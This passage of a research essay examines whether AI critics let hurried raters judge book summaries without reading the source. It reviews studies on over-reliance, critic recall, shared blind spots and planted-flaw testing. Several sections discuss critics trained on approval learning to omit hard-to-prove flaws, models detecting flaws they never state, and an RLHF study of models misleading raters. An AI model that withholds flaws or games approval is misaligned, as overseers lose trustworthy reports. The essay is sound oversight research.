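The kind of help seems to matter more for complex answers. For the location and the technology, it hardly affected accuracy. For the threats, the main finding and the recommendations, which required combining information, people with the explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full article, and they accepted more answers. People with the paragraphs were also less accurate than people with the article, but that difference could be chance. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. If the result holds up, it matters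 for book summaries, in which many claims combine events from several chapters.

The articles were short news pieces for the general public. People with the full text took about 46 seconds per judgment, or less than four minutes for an article's five answers. Three paragraphs are a sizable part of such an article but a tiny part of a novel. Matching by vocabulary also hardly worked when Hicke and colleagues tried to link summary sentences to the chapters of novels. Three paragraphs from a book would therefore probably miss the deciding passage much more often.

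### Evidence without a verdict

A larger Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), separated an assistant's evidence from its conclusions. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

The assistant split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence.

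On its own, the AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. Individual raters without help judged 75.1 percent correctly, and their majority vote was right for 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, the AI was right for 60.5 percent and the raters' vote was right for 71.3 percent. When the researchers used the raters' votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent.

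They then tested nine ways of helping raters with the uncertain sentences, along with a condition without help. Each of the ten conditions had a separate group of about 72 people. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences in three of the conditions.

| What raters saw | AI is right | AI is wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
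| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 percent figure can be calculated from the other two in its row. When raters saw quotations without a conclusion, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters even more where it was right, but also led them to repeat many of its mistakes, even though the screen warned that the information could be misleading.

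A verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also caused over-reliance. With a verdict alone, the drop in accuracy where the AI was wrong was small enough that it could have been chance. Search results without selected quotations neither helped nor hurt, and the same was true of a debate format in which raters saw one full case for each verdict. Jain and colleagues note that the debate had twice as much text as any other format and that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

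In a follow-up, more raters judged the uncertain sentences using only the search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right 84.5 percent of the time, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3 percent. Some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the gain over 89.3 percent.

The benefit did not last. In a later round with more practiced raters, individual accuracy without help was 82.7 percent on the full set, up from 75.1. On the uncertain sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the complete output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. A developer who tests an assistant only once, with new raters, may therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping.

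Sending only uncertain cases to people would suit a hurried rater. The 280 sentences are about 15 percent of the set, or about three claims in a 20-claim summary. But the method needs a critic whose confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers also chose the 62 percent cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

Every form of help also slowed raters down in the DeepMind study, where they could do their own research online and read the assistant's material as well. In the CSIRO study, the paragraphs saved time because they replaced an article.

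The evidence also came from web searches, not from one long source. If the assistant picked poor quotations, a rater could look for other pages. Someone rating a summary of a novel has only the novel, and may never see a passage the critic leaves out.

### Trust and attention

People who trust an assistant may be less likely to look at its evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a model's verdict, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants also saw the model's level of certainty and could click to open the two documents its verdict was based on. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

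Participants who trusted the AI more used the evidence less often (correlation −0.29) and followed the AI's advice more often (0.43). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The link with evidence use was fairly weak, since trust accounted for only about 8 percent of the differences in how often people used the evidence. The researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted the AI less because of what they found in the documents.

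Explanations replaced some of the reading. Without an explanation, 83 percent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 or 57 percent with one, depending on its type. But participants accepted wrong verdicts about as often in either case, 36 percent of the time without an explanation and 32 or 39 percent with one.

This result looks better than the CSIRO one, perhaps because these participants could compare the explanation with the documents. But raters in the DeepMind study also had quotations beside the reasoning, and they still relied on the reasoning too much. The two tasks are hard to compare because participants in the fact-checking study could ask for more research instead of giving a verdict. Warren and colleagues also warn that people may be less able to notice selective quoting when documents are longer or more complex.

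Trust can also change from one case to the next. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed a series of patients from written descriptions. For each patient, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

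These rates cover only cases in which the doctor had first disagreed with the AI, so they measure changes of mind. In this study and a similar one with science questions, the researchers showed people reasons against the AI's suggestion when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. This reduced both kinds of error by up to 38 percent. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance.

A developer could try the same with raters of summaries, but two parts of the set-up would be hard to copy. A doctor has an informed first opinion to compare with the AI's, while a rater who has not read the novel is mostly guessing. Raters of a new summary also get no feedback after each case. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably estimate trust from behavior alone, so the developer would also have to keep asking raters about their trust.

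A critic that gives no verdict can still influence a rating by directing the rater's attention to certain points. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, had ChatGPT write a detailed critique, without a score, of one paper submitted to an AI conference. Four people then scored the paper with the critique in front of them. All four could open the paper, and two did. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

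Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have drawn all the raters' scores toward the middle, and that how a critique presents issues affects which ones people notice. ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 based on the same critique, so the text did not determine the score. With one paper and four raters, the narrow spread could also be chance.

The same thing could happen with a book summary. If a critic lists five wrong names and dates, the rater may spend the fifteen minutes on those and never check whether the summary leaves out the main plot. Raters who see the same list also tend to agree with each other, and a developer could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

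### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance, which researchers often explain as a bias or misplaced trust, is largely a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer, and rely on the AI when the effort is too great.

One study used mazes to test whether people check an AI's answer or simply follow it. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Checking the path is much easier than solving a large maze, but saves little effort in a small one.

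In the first experiment, with 340 people, over-reliance on bare suggestions was higher in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Drawing the path made no difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had expected it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes too, so it apparently has to save people a lot of effort before they change what they do.

In further experiments, over-reliance fell when the explanation was easier to check, such as a line drawn on the maze instead of written directions like "left, up, right". It also fell when the researchers paid more for right answers. The effort of checking may also explain why some explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier studies, since reading an AI's explanation of a short passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

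*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) similarly argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification. A path drawn through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A quotation from the page where Clara signs the deed is almost as easy to check, but a critic's argument that the novel is really about her quarrel with her brother is much harder.

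In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and about half said they do so selectively, depending on factors such as the stakes and their own knowledge. But people may overstate how often they check. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants clicked on at least one linked source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In their own study, where the documents opened on the same screen, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim.

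In a simplified form, checking pays for the rater if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the critic is wrong, L is what the rater loses by accepting a wrong verdict, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a rater earns $12 an hour, as in the CSIRO study, and the critic is wrong one time in ten. Reading a 100-word passage takes 45 seconds, or 15 cents' worth of time. If reading it always reveals the error, checking pays only if a wrong verdict costs the rater more than $1.50. If the rater has to read four chapters, which takes an hour and forty minutes, the time is worth $20 and the threshold is $200.

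A more accurate critic makes fewer errors, but it also gives a sensible rater less reason to check for them. If the critic is wrong only one time in a hundred, the thresholds rise to $15 and $2,000. A rater who earns an hourly wage also usually loses nothing by accepting a wrong verdict, because nobody finds out. The mistake instead harms the developer, who trains the next summarizer on the rating.

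Paying raters for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance in the DeepMind study. Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent of their verdicts right. With this incentive, unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4 to 67.1 percent. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters.

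One possible reason is that these were hard cases in which even a careful reader could not easily see the mistake, whereas in the maze, more effort was enough to find the wall. Paying raters can get them to look at the evidence, but it doesn't help if the evidence on the screen doesn't show the error.

### What to expect with longer sources

Under the cost-benefit account, how a longer source affects over-reliance depends on the critique. If a critic gives only a verdict, the rater has to search the source to check it. That takes longer in a novel than in an article, so over-reliance should increase, as it did in the larger mazes.

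When the critic quotes a passage that settles a claim, raters can check the claim as quickly for a novel as for a short story. The quotation saves far more work for the novel, so it should reduce over-reliance on the critic more. When the claim is about themes or emphasis, a quotation saves little work, and most raters will probably follow the critic or ignore it instead of checking.

Misleading quotations could be the most serious problem. In the maze experiments, the drawn path always exposed a wrong answer, but a quotation of Clara's lie to the banker would not. A conscientious rater would read the quotation, find that it matches the critique, and stop checking. Higher pay or a forced pause would help little, because the rater would believe they had already checked.

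No published study appears to have tested these predictions by varying the length of the source. The maze results support them only by analogy, and the CSIRO study's finding on complex answers is at most weak evidence. A direct test could give two groups the same claims about a novel and the same critiques, some of them wrong. One group would have access to only the chapter containing the deciding passage, and the other would have the whole book. If the account is right, the group with the whole book should accept more of the wrong critiques when the critiques include no quotations, and adding quotations from the deciding passage should remove most of the difference between the groups.

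## What it means when the critic reports no flaw

If a critic disputes three of the 20 claims in a book summary and quotes the book each time, the rater can read the three passages and judge each objection. The critique doesn't cover the other 17 claims or anything the summary leaves out, so the rater has no passages to check for those. Most of the rating therefore depends on how reliably the critic reports flaws when they exist.

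### The argument that critiques can replace reading

The case for giving a rater critiques instead of the book has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A critic can put every serious flaw in a summary into words.
2. The critic finds these flaws.
3. It reports the ones it finds.
4. The rater can check each report cheaply.
5. Therefore, a summary is good if no report of a serious flaw survives the rater's check.

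Judging an answer good because the critic reports no flaw resembles the definition of a good answer in OpenAI's critique study. That definition requires that the rater would find no possible critique valid. But a rater sees only the few critiques that the critic wrote, so this judgment also assumes that the critic finds the serious flaws and reports them.

A factual error in a summary is easy to put into words. A critique can correct it in one sentence, for example by saying that Clara gives the mill to the workers. But Saunders and colleagues point out that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance without being able to explain why a particular photo does not show a dog. Similarly, a reader might sense that a summary makes a bitter novel sound cozy, yet find no sentence in it that is wrong. The researchers list this as a limit of their whole approach, which cannot expose a flaw that the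 model is unable to express.

The best reason to expect a critic to find the flaws is that it has the whole book, and finding mistakes is often easier than avoiding them. But the critic is often the same model as the summarizer, or a similar one, so it may misread a chapter in the same way.

The developer can instruct the critic to list every flaw it finds, and a critic trained to imitate careful readers has no obvious reason to leave any out. But models seem to detect some flaws that their critiques never mention, and training on raters' approval could make this worse.

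Cheap checking works for flaws that a deciding passage can settle, but not for unsupported claims or misleading quotations.

When the critic reports no flaw, the rater cannot tell from the screen whether the summary is flawless or the critic missed something. A rater who gets a critique they cannot check knows that it is unverified, and can leave the claim open or ask someone to look in the book.

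### Whether trust has only moved

The opposing argument is that the rater can look at the evidence when a critic reports a flaw, but has no evidence to look at when it reports nothing. Any confidence the rater gains from that must come from a belief that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one. The rater then has to trust the critic about the unread book instead of the summarizer.

Defenders of critics can reply that relying on one may still be an improvement. People rely on smoke alarms they could not build because somebody has tested that kind of alarm with real smoke. A developer can test a critic in a similar way, by planting errors in summaries of books that people have read and counting how many it reports. Testing the summarizer on those books would only show how often it goes wrong, while a critic with a known record helps to sort the good summaries from the bad ones.

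But the reply seems right to me only for the narrow task the critic was tested on. A critic that reliably catches wrong names in detective novels hasn't been shown to catch missing themes in family sagas. The reply also gives up the original claim that the rater judges the summary from evidence. The rater instead relies on the critic's test results, and how reasonable that is depends on how good those results are.

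### How much silence is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a summary contains a serious flaw, before the critic has looked at it. Let *r* be the critic's recall, here the chance that it reports a serious flaw when there is one. Let *f* be its false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports a serious flaw in a summary that has none. If the critic reports nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the summary is flawed anyway:

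P(flaw | silence) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When the critic reports no flaw, the probability that the summary is still flawed is a fraction. Its numerator is the share of all summaries that are flawed but that the critic doesn't flag. Its denominator is the share of all summaries, flawed or sound, that the critic doesn't flag.

Take 1,000 summaries, of which 300 have a serious flaw, and a critic with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. It stays silent on 630 of the 700 sound summaries. The rest depends on its recall:

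| Recall | Flawed summaries it passes | Sound summaries it passes | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |
| 60% | 120 | 630 | 16% |
| 45% | 165 | 630 | 21% |
| 10% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

In the last row, the critic is as likely to report no flaw in a flawed summary as in a sound one, so the rater learns nothing from that report. A report of no flaw is evidence that the summary is sound only if the critic's recall is higher than its false-alarm rate. The 45 percent row matches the share of planted flaws that OpenAI's raters, who could read the texts, found with a critic's help.

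Recall matters much more here than the false alarm rate. If a critic with 60 percent recall never raised a false alarm, the chance of a serious flaw when it reports none would fall only from 16 to about 15 percent. That chance also depends on how often the summarizer makes serious errors. If 60 percent of its summaries had a serious flaw, there would still be a 40 percent chance of one after a critic with 60 percent recall reported none.

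Some models come close to the bottom row. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check steps in difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the great majority of steps correct, regardless of their source, so its approval was weak evidence that any particular step was correct. All three models in that comparison also had more trouble catching errors made by stronger models, so a critic's recall may fall when the developer upgrades the summarizer.

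A critic can also write a lot without reporting a serious flaw. In one randomly chosen example from Saunders and colleagues, the model wrote five critiques of a summary about human rights policy, and all five were about the spelling of "principals". A rater should treat a critic that reports only minor flaws the same as one that reports none.

### Flaws a model detects but does not state

Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model's critiques included all the information in its judgments. The model wrote two summaries for the same question, and the researchers picked the better one by two methods. One method used the model's estimate of how likely each summary was to have a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. People then rated the quality of the summaries each method picked.

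The model's bare estimates led to better choices of summary than its critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Showing the person eight critiques instead of one helped, but still seemed to fall short of the estimates. In another test, the model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Its estimate of whether a summary was flawed again worked better than its score for its best critique, no matter how many critiques it wrote.

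This does not prove that the model detected specific flaws and left them out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes have recognized the style of a writer whose summaries were often poor, which is a useful clue but not itself a flaw. The gap also depended on the task, and it was reversed for addition and for multiple-choice reading questions, perhaps because a program that had the right answers screened the critiques.

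Newer studies have found similar gaps by looking inside models. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where a model's internal states separate right from wrong answers better than anything in its observable output. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier reading the internal states of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, ranked a hazardous medical case above a harmless one 98.2 percent of the time. The model's written answers flagged only 45.1 percent of the hazards.

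Those two percentages measure different things, and part of the gap may be excessive reluctance to say that something is wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered yes every time, so as a critic it would have had a recall of zero.

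The probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well, but its threshold for answering "no" was far too high. Adjusting that threshold, without retraining the model, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In a maze task that was too hard for the model, the researchers found almost no information about the correct answer in its internal states either, so there was no correct judgment to recover.

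For an AI that critiques book summaries, the easiest way to use these results would be to show the rater its overall estimate of whether the summary is flawed, beside its critiques. If the critic names no flaw but rates the summary as probably flawed, the rater should not be reassured by the lack of critiques. The rater still couldn't check the estimate, but could pass the summary to someone with time to check it against the book.

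Reading the model's internal states directly is less dependable. Wen and colleagues tried one such method, which had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The method did little better than chance on wrong programs from a model with ordinary training.

### Blind spots that critic and summarizer share

A critic cannot report a flaw that it does not detect. OpenAI trained one model both to summarize and to criticize, so that the critic could detect any mistake the summarizer could. By the same logic, the critic probably shares the summarizer's misunderstandings.

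*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than the other models', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. These figures account for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were.

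Suppose a critic accepts 30 percent of another model's flawed summaries. It would accept about 50 percent of its own flawed summaries at the lowest of those ratios, and about 79 percent at the highest. In the example with 300 flawed summaries in 1,000, a summary would then have a 19 or 27 percent chance of being flawed when the critic reports no flaw, compared with 12.5 percent when the critic checks the other model's work. Medical images are very unlike novels, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

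In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues found the same pattern in 37 models on nine sets of problems, mostly in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Checking helped most when the model that checked an answer came from a different family than the model that wrote it, and it helped less the more alike the two were. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

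Using another company's model helps, but does not make the critic independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

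*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it looks, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Questions about a book don't have this problem, because the answer is already in the text.

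A critic and the model that wrote the summary could share a blind spot by giving too much weight to the same parts of a book. Most of the models in Hicke and colleagues' study overemphasized the endings of novels. A critic with the same habit would not report a flaw in a summary that skipped the middle.

*VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can also catch its own errors, because checking is a different job from writing. The checker can concentrate on one claim, look up evidence for it, compare conflicting drafts, and follow a human-written checklist. If the summarizer got the sale of the mill wrong because it was handling 30 chapters at once, the same model might well find the deed in chapter 24 when asked only about the mill. But if it misunderstands the deed, rereading it may not help.

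### Training a critic on raters' approval

A developer might train the critic by rewarding it whenever a rater approves a critique. But a rater can only respond to critiques they see. If the critic leaves out a serious flaw, the rater does not know, and the critic is not penalized.

Rewarding a critic for approval could teach it to leave flaws out. Raters will usually approve a critique about a wrong name, because a quotation can easily prove it. They will more often reject a critique about a neglected theme, which is harder to prove. If the critic is penalized for rejections, it will learn to report wrong names and omit neglected themes. Its approval rate would rise while its recall fell, and the flaws it omitted would be the ones raters are least able to find themselves.

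The best-known evidence on approval training is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. Their model, which wrote answers rather than critiques, won more approval from hurried raters without becoming much more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story the questions were about. The model in training saw only the beginning of the story, which was too little to determine the answer in more than 85 percent of cases.

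When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model and gave both models the full story, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they used the newer model but cut the story as before, this reward hacking also disappeared, but accuracy barely improved. They tested only one of the original set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human raters.

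In the version of the critique posted as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from one of the reward models because real people cannot check long texts in limited time. This setup does not represent ordinary training well, but it is close to the situation of a rater who hasn't read the novel, except that the summarizer of a novel has the whole book. Neither team reported a run in which the writer had the full story and the reward model did not, so the question that matters most for book summaries is still open.

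In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained five critics on an AI judge's preferences between critiques, then trained the same five again with rewards for critiques that led to better revisions. Before training, an AI judge preferred answers revised using one critic's feedback to the originals 70.8 percent of the time. This rose to 72.3 percent with the first method and 81.1 percent with the second. For another critic, training on preferences made revisions worse. So the critiques a judge likes best are not always the most useful, and even useful critiques can miss many flaws.

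Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, also found a problem with rewarding revisions. On school mathematics problems, some rewards made the critic so cautious that it left wrong answers alone, and another made it so aggressive that it turned right answers into wrong ones. It helped to first reward the critic for correctly judging whether the answer was right. This requires knowing the right answer, which for a book summary means using planted flaws or people who have read the book.

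Even if a critic never changes, its recall can fall when the developer trains the summarizer to produce summaries in which the critic reports fewer flaws. Suppose 15 percent of summaries have a serious factual error and another 15 percent a serious omission, and the critic reports 90 percent of the errors but only 30 percent of the omissions. Its overall recall is 60 percent. Training might then remove all the factual errors and leave the omissions. The summaries are better, but the critic's recall is now 30 percent, and a report of no flaw lowers the chance of a flaw only from 15 to 12 percent. If training also increased omissions because the critic rarely reports them, and 30 percent of summaries now had a serious one, the chance of a flaw after a report of no flaw would be 25 percent, up from 16 percent before training.

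### Whether another critic solves the problem

If two critics each have 60 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent, a 30 percent chance of a flaw falls to about 8 percent when neither reports one. If the second critic always gives the same verdict as the first, the chance falls only to 16 percent, the same as with one critic. The rater cannot tell from the two reports which case applies.

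In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one model and containing 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another company together found 56.7 percent.

Some of that gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model. A cheaper outside model was no better on its own than the original model. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40 percent of errors. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 10 percent, there would still be a 17 percent chance of a flaw when that pair reported none, compared with 21 percent for the two same-model reviews.

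A second critic could also check the first. Saunders and colleagues describe a chain in which one model criticizes a summary, another criticizes that critique, and the person judges only the last step. As in a debate, this protects the rater from bad critiques. But when the first critic says nothing about a false claim, the second has no statement to criticize. It can only look for the flaw in the summary, as the first critic did, and it may miss it too.

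A developer could get around this by requiring the first critic to quote a supporting passage for every claim it accepts. The second critic could then challenge the quotation. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to find supporting quotations, but did not test whether they help raters. A hurried rater would still have time to read one short passage for each of 20 claims. Raters would then have evidence in many cases where the critic would otherwise have said nothing. This would not help with omissions, because when an event is left out there is no claim to find a quotation for.

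In theory, a chain of critics can end once the rater can judge the last step alone. This works if the next critic answers every false statement, including a false "no serious flaw", with a refutation the rater can recognize. The theory ensures this by assuming the models have unlimited computing power. Real critics don't, so we have to assume that some critic in the chain will find the flaw and report it, which is the same assumption the argument for replacing reading began with.

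Adding critics makes it easier to believe that they would have caught any flaw, if they tend to miss different things. Their agreement doesn't show this, because critics with the same blind spot would also agree. To find out, someone has to take some of the summaries that every critic passed and check them against the book.

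## Testing a critic against people who have read the source

To measure a critic's recall, a developer needs summaries with known flaws. The developer can plant flaws in good summaries, hire people who have already read the books, or draw summaries at random and pay someone to read each book and check its summary. Planting flaws is the cheapest option, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Only some books have people available who have already read them. Random checks measure what the developer wants to know, but each novel takes so many hours to read that the sample stays small.

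### Planted flaws

A tester could take an accurate summary of Clara's novel and change one sentence so that she sells the mill to her brother. The tester then knows which flaw the critic should report. The share of these planted flaws that the critic reports estimates its recall, and any serious flaw it reports in the unchanged summary is a false alarm.

The main reason to plant errors is that natural ones are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to an AI conference with the papers and found 20 cases of invented content. At that rate, they would have to check about 5,800 reviews to find 100 cases.

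OpenAI planted flaws in summaries for its 2022 critique study. Its 2024 study of a code critic, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, relied mainly on planted bugs to train and test the critic. Hired programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They could try a critic on the altered code, and aimed for bugs it missed in at least one of three attempts. They also rated critiques of the code, partly on whether each one mentioned the planted bug. The AI critics caught substantially more of these bugs than hired reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

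The study also used natural bugs that raters had noticed earlier in ChatGPT's code. People found these easier to spot than the planted bugs, as expected for bugs that had already been caught once. The planted bugs were more severe on average. So neither set was typical of the errors ChatGPT makes.

Planted flaws can also be far too easy to find. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) asked models to mark the wrong words in long descriptions of images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 out of 1 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. A planted error changes one spot in a correct text, while a real error affects the rest of what the model writes. If a tester changes only the sentence about the sale, the summary may still mention the workers running the mill two sentences later. A summarizer that mistakenly concludes that Clara sold the mill will probably make her brother the owner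 from then on, leaving no contradiction.

However, the models ranked in much the same order on both kinds of error, so planted flaws may show which of two critics is better even when they don't measure how good either one is.

A tester can also arrange for the summarizer to make its own mistakes. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for invented content, calls such errors semi-natural. One test it describes withholds text that the model needs to answer a question. For a novel, the tester could give the summarizer every chapter except the one in which Clara signs the deed, and see what it makes up about the mill. The tester still chooses where the error occurs.

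Omissions need a separate test. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, altered notes of medical consultations and had AI judges score each altered note and its original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges' ability to tell the two apart was 0.79 to 0.94 when the altered note contained added or changed content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37 percent of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6 percent of complete notes. A developer who plants only wrong facts would therefore overestimate the critic's recall.

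Planting an omission is also difficult. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the researchers' checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A tester who wanted to remove Clara's quarrel with her brother from a summary would have the same trouble, because the quarrel affects most of the plot. Testers can cleanly remove only isolated facts, so the omissions they plant may not be typical.

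A critic's recall means little without its false-alarm rate, whatever flaws the tester plants. OpenAI found that code critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also reported more bugs that didn't exist, and it did not know which balance would be best for training.

### People who have already read the book

*FABLES* recruited people who had already read the books for pleasure, so nobody had to read a whole book for the study. Its 14 readers listed novels from 2023 and 2024 that they had finished, and the researchers bought electronic copies of 26. Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split each summary into about 24 claims. A reader, who could consult the book, marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. Each reader spent about 11 hours on the five summaries of a book and earned $200 for it.

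The readers marked 91 percent of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, and 69 to 78 percent of the other models' claims. The researchers examined 205 of the unfaithful claims and found that only 37 percent directly contradicted the book, while half required indirect reasoning to refute. In one summary, for instance, a character stirs up tension with a palace server. The reader objected that the encounter only shows someone being protective of another character, and that nothing in the book implies tension. A critic that looks only for contradicting sentences would miss many errors of this kind.

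The partly supported claims make recall harder to define. Readers marked 5 percent of the claims in GPT-4's summaries as unfaithful and another 16 percent as partly supported. A critic that reported every unfaithful claim and nothing else would have a recall of 100 percent if partly supported claims don't count as flaws, and about 22 percent if they do.

An audit of AI-written medical notes suggests how much the standard for judging flaws can matter. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an AI model reviewed the same suspected errors under two instructions, confirming 9.3 percent under the strict one and 79.0 percent under the lenient one. Human readers may not vary that much, but a developer should still define a serious flaw in writing before anyone sees the critic's reports.

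Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, had readers write the claims themselves. Their test, NoCha, contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. In an example on the NoCha website, the two claims differ on whether a character called Nusis works out which type of portal a key opens. She does not, because the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

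A model receives the whole book with one claim at a time and gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. A critic that calls every claim false would judge half of the claims correctly but would get no credit for any pair. Random guessing would get 25 percent of the pairs right.

To check the labels, Karpinska and colleagues hired other people who had read the same books. These readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels, or 97 percent. The whole set cost only $3,330 because nobody had to be paid to read the books.

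Both studies chose recent books because a model may have memorized older ones. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, models sometimes summarized a classic better from memory than from its text. A critic trained on *Pride and Prejudice* can correct a summary of it without being given the book, but that is little evidence of how it would do on a new novel. Changing the names doesn't solve this, because GPT-4 Turbo identified both the books and the changes when Karpinska and colleagues gave it excerpts from famous novels with the main names swapped.

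However, a model from late 2026 may have been trained on the novels in *FABLES*, even though they were recent when the dataset was built, and perhaps on the readers' verdicts, which are public. The NoCha researchers kept most of their claims private to prevent this and planned to add new books.

Prior readers also choose their own books, mostly popular fiction, so their verdicts may not apply to a 400-page engineering report that nobody reads for pleasure. For such a report, the developer could ask whoever wrote it to judge the critiques. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to judge summaries of 25 of their unpublished stories, which no model could have seen in training. All three models tested made factual mistakes in more than half of their summaries, and AI ratings of the summaries did not correlate well with the writers' ratings. Writers know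 their text better than anyone, although they may judge a summary by what they meant to write. The stories were also short, at under 10,000 tokens.

### How well models check claims about whole books

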